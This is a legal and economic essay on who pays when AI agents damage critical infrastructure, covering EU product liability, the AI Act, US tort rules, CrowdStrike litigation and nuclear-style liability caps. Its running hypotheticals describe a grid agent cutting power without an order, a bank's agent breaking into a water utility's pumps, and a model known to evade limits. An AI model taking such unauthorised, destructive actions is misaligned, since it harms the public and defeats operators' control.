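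Germany debated how much evidence companies should have to disclose to victims. At a hearing in April, described in Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), a representative of the chambers of commerce warned that the bill protected trade secrets too weakly and could make products more expensive. A consumer federation wanted victims to have a right to evidence before suing, and a right to evidence from third parties. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, saw little practical need for disclosure before a lawsuit, since a company with good evidence would show it voluntarily to deter a hopeless claim. According to A&O Shearman, the Bundestag allowed disclosure only during a lawsuit, but extended it to third parties and added an expert procedure to protect secrets. Families suing the integrator in Germany could therefore ask the court for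 the utility's control-room records without suing the utility.

The directive also contains presumptions, which a defendant can rebut. The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required;
- the product did not comply with mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

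Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. If a case is so complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or a causal link even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that is easier for claimants to satisfy, though Reed Smith question whether the directive allows it.

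In the blackout, the families would say that cutting off 10 gigawatts without an order is an obvious malfunction. The integrator might reply that the agent had not malfunctioned, because it was working competently towards the wrong goal. A judge would probably not accept such a fine distinction, because the preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, where nobody could seriously dispute the defect. If the judge did accept it, the families could fall back on the presumption for complex cases. The integrator could not rebut either presumption just by proving that it had followed a recognised standard, although it could under Htin's American proposal. The integrator would have to show that the agent was not defective or that the defect did not cause the deaths.

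A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. If judges treat all copies of an AI model version as one series, a single successful lawsuit could help everyone harmed by that version.

Victims have three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, unless they have already sued. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, even if it results from the system's own learning. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests that an update might bring an older product under the new rules. The directive's text supports this only for updates that count as substantial modifications.

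### Who is covered in the blackout

Only people can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Claimant | Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Families of the twelve dead | Funeral costs, lost financial support | Yes, if national law lets relatives claim |
| A resident | Food spoiled in a freezer | Yes, as damaged property |
| A self-employed photographer | A ruined computer used for work and for family life | Yes, but not the work files on it |
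| The utility | $60 million of equipment | No, because it is a company and the equipment is purely professional |
| A self-employed hairdresser | A day's lost income | No, because this is pure economic loss |

A third party's failure does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. If one of the dead was a patient at the hospital whose generator failed, the developer would still owe the family full damages, provided the defect was also a cause of the death. The developer could later try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

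The families would find it harder to use the directive against the utility, because it used the agent but did not make it. But electricity is also a product, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old rules, that the French grid operator Enedis was a producer because it changed the voltage of the current it distributed. If the agent had caused a surge that set houses on fire, residents could probably sue the utility as a manufacturer. When the current stops, it is hard to say that anyone received defective electricity, so the families would have to rely on other national law.

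The water utility whose pumps the bank's agent wrecked cannot claim under the directive, because it is a company and used the pumps only for its business. Most infrastructure operators are in the same position, so the new rules give them almost no help when an agent breaks into their systems.

### The AI Act's rules for infrastructure

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, gives victims no right to damages, but a breach of the duties it imposes can support a claim under other laws. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity (European Union, 2024, Annex III, point 2). Hospitals and payment systems are not on that list, although other parts of the Act cover some medical AI.

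Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. In the blackout, the provider is the integrator. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of its data, document the design, and build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the system. It must also make the system accurate, robust and secure, and monitor it after the sale. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If using the system as instructed may still be dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider.

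A utility that turned a general-purpose agent into a safety component would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would have to cooperate unless it had clearly ruled out such uses. Under the 2026 amendments, it could be fined for failing to do so.

It is unclear whether the grid agent is a safety component. The European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure could function without. A fire alarm fits that description. An agent that balances supply and demand helps run the grid, so the more a utility relied on it, the less it would fit. But the Act's definition is wider, because it includes any component whose failure endangers people or property.

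The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives examples of which systems are high-risk, based on draft guidelines. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or grid stability is high-risk. A demand forecaster is not, and neither is a system that warns the control centre of a possible outage, partly because it does not act by itself. The examples are not fully consistent, because they also list anomaly detection as not high-risk if a person checks the results. They suggest that an agent able to switch circuits itself would be high-risk, but an integrator could plausibly argue that its product only optimises and automates the grid.

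These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole product line, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units without complying. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early, though the exemption may not last long for agents they redesign often. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some used by publicly owned utilities, must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

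Once the duties apply, the families could cite a breach in a product liability claim, because a court presumes a product is defective if it did not comply with mandatory safety requirements. That rule does not expressly mention the AI Act. But the directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required means of logging, and the AI Act requires logging in high-risk systems.

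That presumption does not help the families if the agent was sound but the utility failed to supervise it. They would have to use the breach as evidence of fault under national law. In Germany, for example, anyone at fault for breaking a statute meant to protect others must pay for the resulting harm, but the courts have not yet decided which of the AI Act's duties count. Victims cannot rely on the high-risk duties in either kind of claim until December 2027.

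### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion law for claims based on fault. It would have made fault easier to prove without making anyone strictly liable. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty by those who refused. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, and that the AI's output had caused the damage, the court could also have presumed that the breach had led to the output, provided that this was reasonably likely. Both companies and individuals could have used these rules.

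If the utility had left an untrained person in charge of the agent, the families could probably prove that this was careless, but they would also have to prove that a trained supervisor would have stopped the fatal command. Under the proposal, the utility could have had to prove that a trained supervisor would not have stopped it. The water utility would have gained less from the proposal, because an agent that tests a bank's network is probably not high-risk. The disclosure rule would therefore not have applied, and the presumption would have been available only if the judge thought causation excessively difficult to prove.

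The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. In *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, Micallef Grimaud (2026) links the withdrawal to wider worries about over-regulation after the United States turned towards deregulation.

Victims must therefore rely on national fault law, which differs from country to country. German law protects mainly life, health, property and similar rights, while French law covers almost any kind of damage that results from fault. France also makes people strictly liable for things in their custody, but lawyers disagree about whether this includes software. In Malta, Micallef Grimaud expects every case to require a complex analysis of what caused the harm and how the parties were legally related. Judges can make proof somewhat easier by inferring causation from how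 similar accidents usually happen, but this will not help much with AI agents until courts have seen more accidents involving them.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving the gap open. Injured people can already obtain disclosure from manufacturers and rely on presumptions against them, and the proposal relied heavily on AI Act duties that do not yet apply to high-risk systems. By waiting, a legislature can also see how national courts handle claims before it adds more rules. And many companies that buy AI can protect themselves by contract.

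That last argument does not work for a company harmed by an agent it never bought. The water utility has no contract with the bank, cannot use the Product Liability Directive, and may have to prove what happened inside an AI system using records it does not hold. National laws also differ, and the law that applies is usually that of the country where the damage occurred. Because European grids are connected, a single failure could leave families in neighbouring countries with different claims against the same utility.

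The gap also makes it easier to sue manufacturers than operators. A lawyer for the families would therefore focus on the developer and integrator, even if the utility could have prevented the blackout more cheaply by installing an interlock. The developer could try to recover part of the damages from the utility, but in most countries it would have to prove fault without the new rules on evidence. A narrower law could extend the directive's disclosure rules and presumptions to fault claims over AI in critical infrastructure, and let companies use them. Operators would then face similar rules of evidence when sued, and could rely on them in their own claims.

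## Which losses from an outage can be recovered?

In the hypothetical blackout, 240,000 megawatt-hours of demand go unserved. At an assumed $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the loss is $2.4 billion, 40 times the $60 million of ruined equipment. Much of the $2.4 billion is lost business, which shops and factories would have trouble recovering from anyone in most American states. European product liability law excludes the same kind of loss.

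### What a lost megawatt-hour is worth

Economists call the $10,000 figure the value of lost load, which is the average loss to customers for each megawatt-hour they wanted and did not get. It is far higher than the price of electricity, around $200 per megawatt-hour for an American household, because a shop that saves a few dollars on its bill during an outage may lose a day's sales. Researchers usually estimate the value of lost load by asking customers what an outage would cost them or what they would pay to avoid one.

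Estimates of the loss per megawatt-hour unserved vary widely. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest, uses $10,000 in its market rules. A 2024 survey for ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, by the consultancy Brattle Group arrived at about $35,700. At those values, the loss from the blackout is between $2.4 billion and $8.6 billion, so the assumed figure is at the cautious end. The consultancy ICF estimated that the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada left about 920,000 megawatt-hours unserved and cost $6.8 billion to $10.3 billion. That is roughly $7,400 to $11,200 per megawatt-hour, at 2003 prices.

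Averages also hide large differences between customers. In 2015 Sullivan, Schellenberg and Blundell published estimates for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that put the cost of a 16-hour outage at about $1,300 per megawatt-hour for households, $12,700 for larger businesses and $258,000 for small businesses, which use little electricity but can do almost nothing without it. Small businesses are also less likely than larger ones to have a lawyer or a backup generator.

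### The rule against claims for lost business

An English case from 1973, *Spartan Steel v. Martin*, illustrates which losses courts allow a company to recover. Contractors digging up a road cut a power cable, leaving a steel company without electricity for more than 14 hours. The company recovered £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It did not recover the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

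Most American courts would reach the same result. A business can usually recover profits it lost because of damage to its own property, but not profits it lost only because the power was off. If the grid agent caused a surge that burned out a bakery's ovens, the bakery could claim for the ovens and for the bread it could not bake until it replaced them. A bakery next door that lost power but had no damage could not claim for the bread it was unable to bake.

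Judges give several reasons for this rule, which can look arbitrary. The best known is that without it, claims would never end. In 1931 Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". If a closed restaurant could sue, so could its fish supplier, the supplier's driver and the garage that repairs the driver's van. The California Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in a 2019 case about a leak at a gas storage field near Los Angeles that had driven thousands of residents from their homes for months. Local businesses had lost their customers, but the court could find no principled way to decide how close to the leak a business had to be to recover, and it rejected all their claims.

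Courts also worry that liability would be out of proportion to fault. An engineer at the integrator might carelessly enter one wrong setting, and the company would owe $2.4 billion. This is a reason to limit the total, but it doesn't explain why most victims should get nothing.

The third reason is that victims can often protect themselves more cheaply. A hospital knows what an hour without power would cost it and can buy a generator, while an ice-cream maker can insure its stock. A utility that had to compensate everyone would have to raise its prices, so households would help pay to protect factories that have far more to lose. This argument is persuasive for short local outages but weaker for a day-long regional blackout, because generators run out of fuel and many business insurance policies exclude failures of the public grid.

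William Bishop, a legal scholar, added an economic argument in 1982. Some lost business is not lost to society, because customers go to a competitor or come back the next day. If damages awards ignored this, companies would spend too much on preventing accidents. The argument works best for local outages, because a wider outage can shut down competitors too.

The main objection to the rule is that it leaves most of an outage's cost on the public and so weakens the incentive to prevent outages. Suppose a court again values the deaths and equipment in the blackout at $200 million, and a precaution costing $5 million a year would cut the yearly probability of such a blackout by one percentage point. For a company liable only for the deaths and equipment, the precaution would save $2 million a year in expected damages, so the company would not buy it. If the other $2.4 billion in losses is included,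 the precaution would prevent $26 million of expected harm a year, more than five times its cost.

Some lawmakers and courts have made exceptions. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress let fishermen and others recover profits lost to a spill even if they did not own the damaged property. New Jersey's highest court ruled in 1985 that an airline could sue a railway for business it lost when a chemical accident forced it to evacuate a terminal at Newark airport, because the railway had particular reason to foresee harm to that airline. In New Jersey, a factory might succeed with the same argument if the developer knew that the factory depended on one AI-controlled substation. The argument would fail for the millions of other people in the blackout, because the developer had no particular reason to foresee harm to any one of them.

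### The 1977 New York blackout

New York City lost power for about a day in July 1977 after lightning struck transmission lines and the electricity company, Consolidated Edison, failed to disconnect some customers in time to keep power on for the rest. A grocery chain, Food Pageant, persuaded a jury that the company had committed gross negligence, which the judge defined as failing to take even slight care. The chain won $40,500 for spoiled food and lost business, and New York's highest court upheld the verdict in 1981.

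In *Koch v. Consolidated Edison* (1984), the city and several public bodies sued over the same blackout. The court barred Consolidated Edison from contesting its gross negligence again, because the company had already lost on that point against Food Pageant. But the court rejected the city's claims for lost revenue and for the extra wages paid to police, firefighters and other staff. The city could still try to recover the cost of property that looters had damaged.

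The ruling on repeated arguments could matter more to an AI developer than the ruling on wages. When one version of a model fails in the same way at many utilities, each victim's lawsuit depends on much the same facts. A developer found grossly negligent in the first case might be unable to contest that finding in the second, even if the first claimant had sued for only $40,500. Courts have some discretion over this, but the risk gives a developer a strong reason to settle small claims early.

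*Strauss*, decided a year later, was the case of the tenant who fell on a dark staircase. Consolidated Edison's gross negligence was already settled, and the rule against pure economic loss did not bar the tenant's claim because he had suffered a bodily injury. He still lost because the judges shared Cardozo's worry about unlimited claims. Victims of a large enough failure may therefore go uncompensated even for injuries.

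### Tariffs and gross negligence

Food Pageant had to prove gross negligence because of Consolidated Edison's tariff. A tariff is the list of prices and conditions that a utility files with its regulator. Once the regulator approves it, it binds customers whether or not they have read it. Many tariffs excuse the utility from paying for interruptions caused by ordinary carelessness. Courts generally enforce these clauses, reasoning that regulators set the utility's prices assuming it would not have to pay such claims. In 1999, the Texas Supreme Court enforced one against a supermarket that had sued Houston's electricity company over losses from an outage.

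An AI agent may make gross negligence harder to prove. In 1977 a person in the control room ignored repeated advice to disconnect customers. If an agent had been making the decision, the claimant would have to look for gross negligence in an earlier choice, such as connecting the agent without an interlock after the developer had warned that the model evaded limits. Texas law also requires proof that the defendant actually knew of an extreme risk and went ahead anyway, and a utility's managers could often say truthfully that they did not know what the agent was about to do.

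The tariff protects the utility but not its suppliers. In a state with rules like New York's, liability for the blackout would be roughly as follows.

| Loss | Claim against the utility | Claim against the integrator or developer |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a customer | Probably only for gross negligence | Yes, for ordinary negligence |
| Death of a non-customer | Perhaps none, after *Strauss* | Yes, for ordinary negligence |
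| A supermarket's spoiled food | Only for gross negligence | Probably, as damaged property |
| Sales lost by a shop with no damage | Perhaps, for gross negligence | Almost certainly not |
| Police overtime | No | Probably not |

Families and supermarkets would therefore have good reason to sue the developer first, even if the utility was more to blame. The developer might also be unable to recover the utility's share from it, because many states allow a defendant to seek contribution only from someone who is also liable to the victim. A regulator could correct this by approving a tariff that withdraws a utility's protection from liability for harm caused by AI systems it connects without an interlock.

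### The Texas winter storm

In February 2021, freezing weather disabled power plants across Texas, and ERCOT, the grid operator, ordered long power cuts to keep the grid from collapsing. The state officially counted 246 deaths from the storm. Thousands of people sued nearly every kind of company in the electricity supply chain, so the cases show how courts treat each kind.

In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that ERCOT had sovereign immunity, which protects governments from lawsuits, even though it is a private non-profit corporation. That December a Texas appeals court ordered the dismissal of claims against power plant owners. It held that they owed no duty to households because they sell electricity into a wholesale market and do not deal with the people who use it.

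The companies that own the local wires deal more directly with people who lose power, but under the tariff, claimants had to show something worse than ordinary negligence. In June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court rejected the argument that these companies had intentionally created a nuisance. It also held that the claimants had not alleged enough facts to show gross negligence, but allowed them to amend that claim.

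A developer would probably compare itself to the power plants, since it too is several steps removed from the household. But the power plants failed to supply electricity, whereas an agent that opens circuit breakers actively cuts people off, and courts are more willing to find a duty when a defendant's own conduct causes the harm. A developer also would not automatically share the immunity of a body like ERCOT, because the Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a government contractor is not immune for mistakes made in exercising its own discretion. An AI company could therefore be the only defendant in the chain without special protection after a future Texas blackout.

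### Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021 criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for several days as a precaution, although the attack did not reach the equipment that controls it. Petrol stations ran dry and prices rose.

Motorists who had paid more for petrol sued Colonial, as did petrol stations that had run out of it. Both groups alleged that the company had neglected its security, but none of them had suffered an injury or property damage, and neither group is known to have recovered anything. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed penalties of nearly $1 million, partly because Colonial had not planned properly for a manual shutdown and restart.

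The case is a useful model for AI agents with unauthorised access, since an infrastructure operator that finds an unknown agent in its network may also shut everything down to be safe. The agent's developer could not easily argue that the operator's decision broke the chain of causation, because a cautious shutdown is a foreseeable response to an intrusion. The developer would have a much better defence against claims by the operator's customers, whose losses would be purely economic.

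### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The closest modern parallel to a widespread AI failure is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, although it did not involve an autonomous agent. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out a defective update to its Falcon security software. The update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* puts the cost to affected companies at an estimated $5.4 billion. The insurance firm Parametrix, which produced that estimate, counted only Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, so the full cost was presumably higher.

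In the terms used for AI systems, the CrowdStrike outage was a malfunction of software with granted access. A developer that replaced the model behind thousands of agents overnight could cause a similar failure. CrowdStrike at least knew what its update was supposed to do, and engineers could find the error and withdraw the update quickly. ITPro reported that, by 24 July, 97 per cent of the affected devices were believed to be working again.

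### Delta's claim

Delta Air Lines had more trouble than its competitors, cancelling an estimated 7,000 flights in five days and affecting more than a million customers, while United cancelled about 1,500 flights, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta estimates its losses at more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024 and is seeking punitive damages. Its *Complaint* (2024) includes claims for breach of contract, computer trespass, fraud, a defective product and gross negligence.

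CrowdStrike replied that Delta was trying to get round their contract, which limits CrowdStrike's liability and caps damages. NBC Philadelphia reported that CrowdStrike relied on Georgia's economic loss rule, which stops a company from recovering lost money by turning a broken contract into a tort claim. That rule holds customers to the contract they agreed to, while the older, related rule in *Spartan Steel* protects defendants from claims by people they have no contract with. CrowdStrike did not ask the judge to dismiss the contract claim, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Seeks Dismissal For Most Of Delta Lawsuit Claims*, presumably because the cap would apply to it.

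On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence by CrowdStrike, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She also let the computer trespass claim continue but dismissed the product liability claim, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Press reports disagree about whether part of the fraud claim survived. The ruling is a modest victory for Delta, because Georgia judges may dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain it cannot succeed.

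Michael Carlinsky, a lawyer for CrowdStrike, said he expected the court either to reject the case or to limit damages to single-digit millions of dollars. Even $9 million would be less than 2 per cent of what Delta says it lost. Gross negligence matters to Delta because Georgia courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual limit on liability against a grossly negligent party. The utility tariffs have a similar threshold, so whether a supplier owes almost nothing or the full loss may depend on whether it took even slight care.

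Delta alleges that CrowdStrike barely tested the update, sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages, and installed it without Delta's knowledge or consent, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. An AI developer can easily avoid the first two allegations. If it tests a new model version on a few customers first and records the results, a claimant will struggle to show that it took no care at all. The allegation about consent may be harder to avoid, since developers often change hosted models without asking each customer. But a computer trespass claim fits a hosted model poorly, because the developer changes software on computers that it controls or rents. It would fit a model installed on a utility's own machines much better.

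CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal of help. A court can reduce damages for losses that a victim could reasonably have avoided. United's quicker recovery is evidence that Delta could have avoided some of its losses. A utility that sued its AI supplier would face the same comparison with any neighbouring utility that had kept its manual controls working.

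The lawsuit has not reached trial. CrowdStrike told investors in its report for the quarter ending in April 2026 that the two companies were still gathering evidence. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in June that they had sued each other.

### The passengers

Passengers from five states brought a class action against CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance. They had paid for hotels, taxis and replacement flights, and some had lost wages or used up holiday. In June 2025 Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case without deciding whether CrowdStrike had been careless (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Order*, 2025).

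Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and barred states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Pitman held that the ban would have blocked the passengers' claims against the airlines, and that it also blocked their claims against CrowdStrike as a supplier. The passengers had argued that CrowdStrike sold the same product to every industry, but Pitman cited their own allegation that airlines depended heavily on the software to show that it was central to airline services. He added that suppliers facing such claims would probably charge airlines more.

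An AI developer that sells to airlines could use this ruling as a defence against claims over delays, and the more essential its system was, the stronger the defence would be. The ruling would not cover an agent that helped to fly an aircraft and caused a crash, because Pitman treated injuries caused by the operation or maintenance of aircraft differently. It would also help little in the hypothetical blackout, since the airline statute does not apply to power companies. A hospital patient harmed by the CrowdStrike outage would not have faced this obstacle either.

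The passengers appealed, and on 20 May 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal in an unpublished ruling with no explanation. They asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026). In September one passenger asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case and resolve a disagreement between appeals courts about how far the airline statute reaches (Curley, 2026).

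The passengers have received more help from the airline than from the company that caused the outage. Delta says it spent millions of dollars on refunds, hotels, food and help with baggage. The US transport department closed its investigation in 2026 after concluding that Delta had refunded passengers promptly.

### The shareholders

CrowdStrike's share price fell by 32 per cent in 11 days, and the company lost $25 billion of its market value. Shareholders led by New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, sued for fraud, arguing that the company had misled investors about its testing. They cited former employees who said that it had no test plans or quality assurance team.

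Pitman also dismissed the shareholders' case in January 2026. Reuters reported that he found two statements about meeting federal security requirements questionable, but that the shareholders had not shown a strong inference that anyone intended to defraud them. They had not adequately alleged severe recklessness either, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026). The shareholders did not appeal, and CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* describes the judgment as final. By mid-April, courts had also dismissed the remaining lawsuits shareholders had brought against directors on the company's behalf.

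For an AI developer, the ruling means that investors can recover their losses only if they show that it knowingly or very recklessly misdescribed its testing. Showing that the testing was poor is not enough. Developers publish far more about the dangers of their products than most software companies do, which gives investors more statements to challenge but makes it harder for them to say they weren't warned. The two statements that troubled Pitman suggest that a specific claim to have met a government requirement is riskier than a general promise of quality.

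### What the outage has cost CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike recorded expenses of $60.1 million from the incident and related matters in the financial year to January 2025, $117.7 million in the next year and $18.1 million in the three months after that. These total about $196 million after insurance, or less than 4 per cent of the estimated $5.4 billion loss. The total does not include the benefit packages CrowdStrike offered customers. The company has made settlement offers, but says the amount is immaterial and that insurance covers all of it.

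Some victims have turned to their own insurers instead. United and its cyber insurer, Homesite, sued each other in July 2026 (Patti 2026, *United Airlines, Cyber Insurer Spar Over CrowdStrike Losses*). Homesite argues that it owes nothing because third parties have already compensated United in full (Law360, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). If Homesite is right, United recovered its losses without any court deciding who was at fault. A small shop with no cyber policy and no contract with CrowdStrike would have had neither option.

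## How much can be collected when the harm exceeds the company's assets?

The outage of July 2024 has cost CrowdStrike about $196 million so far, which it could afford. Some infrastructure failures would cost more than the liable company owns. A court can order such a "judgment-proof" company to pay in full, but the victims will collect only part of the money. The company also has less reason to be careful, because it loses no more in a disaster that costs ten times its assets than in one that just bankrupts it.

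### A precaution the company declines

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its model has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost $500 billion. A precaution costing $150 million a year would cut the probability to 0.1 per cent.

- Society would save 0.1 per cent of $500 billion, or $500 million a year.
- The company would save 0.1 per cent of $50 billion, or $50 million a year.

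The precaution is worth more than three times its cost, but the company would lose $100 million a year by adopting it, so it declines. Neither strict liability nor the certainty that a court would find it negligent would change the company's decision, because either way it can lose only $50 billion.

Now suppose the law caps the company's liability at $200 billion and requires it to insure the full amount. If the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the premium is $400 million a year without the precaution and $200 million with it. The company saves $200 million by spending $150 million, so it takes the precaution. The insurance requirement makes the company pay every year for a remote loss, most of which it could otherwise have escaped through bankruptcy.

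This works only if the premium reflects what the company does. An insurer that can't tell careful developers from careless ones will charge them all the same, so the company will save nothing by taking the precaution. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. In the example, the premium has to fall by at least $150 million, three quarters of the reduction in the insurer's expected loss, before the precaution pays for itself.

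The developer also couldn't buy $200 billion of cover. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that even companies that combine several policies can buy no more than about $20 billion. With that much insurance and its own $50 billion still at stake, the precaution would save the developer $70 million a year, less than half of what it costs.

### Are AI developers judgment-proof?

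Trout examined whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt the leading developers, using their 2025 finances. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would easily survive it, but many smaller start-ups would not. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money, unless the disaster had frightened their investors. Trout concluded that the judgment-proof problem is not the main reason the largest AI companies take too little care, which contradicted Trout's earlier work.

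Trout thinks competition and overconfidence matter more, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident. Trout offers this as an intuition, without evidence, and the conclusion holds only for liabilities of around $20 billion. A $500 billion judgment could ruin even the four giants, whose assets Trout puts in the hundreds of billions.

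A developer's market value also overstates what victims could collect. It would fall after a disaster, and lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as a data centre, would be paid before the victims. Much of the remaining value lies in software, which may sell for little in a bankruptcy, and in the skill of employees, who can leave.

Pacific Gas & Electric, which supplies much of northern California, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in liability for wildfires linked to its equipment. It settled with the victims for $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares. The trust that distributed the money paid roughly 70 per cent of the value of the claims it approved. The utility in the hypothetical blackout might therefore be unable to pay even if a court rejected every defence based on its tariff.

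There is some evidence that the judgment-proof problem affects behaviour as well as compensation. Trout cites, among other studies, Judson Boomhower (2019), who found that environmental damage fell after Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to carry insurance. In theory, a company close to bankruptcy might instead spend too much on precautions, because if a disaster happened, that money would otherwise go to its victims. But with a 0.2 per cent chance of disaster, this effect reduces the company's expected cost of a $150 million precaution by only about $300,000.

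### How the American nuclear scheme works

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance and insurers had no accident record on which to base prices. It passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended it through 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explain who would pay after an accident.

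1. The reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public, even if a supplier made the faulty part. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences.
2. The owner's insurance pays first. Each site must carry $500 million of cover, which a single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells for an average of about $1.5 million a year.
3. If that is not enough, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay in instalments of no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year.
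4. If damages are higher still, each owner can owe another 5 per cent, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
5. The industry's liability ends there, at a total of about $16.3 billion.
6. Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses.

For example, after a $10 billion accident the insurers would pay $500 million and the owners would owe $100 million for each reactor. At the maximum yearly rate, paying this would take them just over four years. The Congressional Research Service notes that the yearly limit protects owners but could delay compensation.

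Compensation above the cap would depend on Congress. According to the U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*, the Act commits Congress to "thoroughly review" the accident and do what is necessary for "full and prompt compensation to the public". It does not specify where the money would come from, and a later Congress could decide to pay less.

No US nuclear accident has cost more than the first layer of insurance, so nobody knows how smoothly the payments from other reactor owners would work. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some of that went to families who had left their homes as a precaution, and some settled a class action by residents for economic loss. Courts applying ordinary negligence law would probably have rejected many of those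 economic claims.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say the cap makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, because plant owners don't pay for the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost the public more than $90 billion and required government money. A similar American accident involving three reactors would have a liability limit of about $48 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Supporters reply that the scheme guarantees victims money that they might get much later, or not at all, through ordinary lawsuits.

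In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office defined the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the cap, then about $10 billion. It estimated the subsidy at less than 1 per cent of the lifetime cost of power from a new plant. *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy*, an article by the campaign group Environment America, argues instead that full insurance would probably make new plants uneconomic.

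Both could be right, because a fair premium may be far below what an insurer would charge. The expected cost of very rare accidents can be small even when each would be enormous. But an insurer asked to cover an unlimited loss that it can't estimate would demand much more than that, or refuse.

In the developer example, full cover for the $500 billion disaster would cost $1 billion a year at a fair price, and cover up to a $200 billion cap would cost $400 million. By the Congressional Budget Office's definition, the cap would be worth the difference to the developer, $600 million a year. But bankruptcy already gives the developer a larger subsidy, because its expected loss without insurance is only $100 million a year.

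### Trout's nuclear model for AI

That comparison is central to Trout's 2024 proposal for strict, exclusive and capped developer liability. A company's assets already limit what victims can collect. A cap set well above those assets, with compulsory insurance up to the same level, gives victims more, even though any cap appears to favor industry. In the example, victims would collect $200 billion instead of $50 billion.

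A "Critical AI Occurrence" would trigger this liability. Lawmakers could define it by the money lost, the kind of technical failure or threat, or what it affected, including critical infrastructure. The blackout would qualify if the definition covered any serious failure of critical infrastructure, but perhaps not if it set a high monetary threshold. If the blackout qualified, the families could collect without proving that anyone was careless. The closed shops could also collect, but only if the law expressly covered lost business. The developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it, but would have few other defences.

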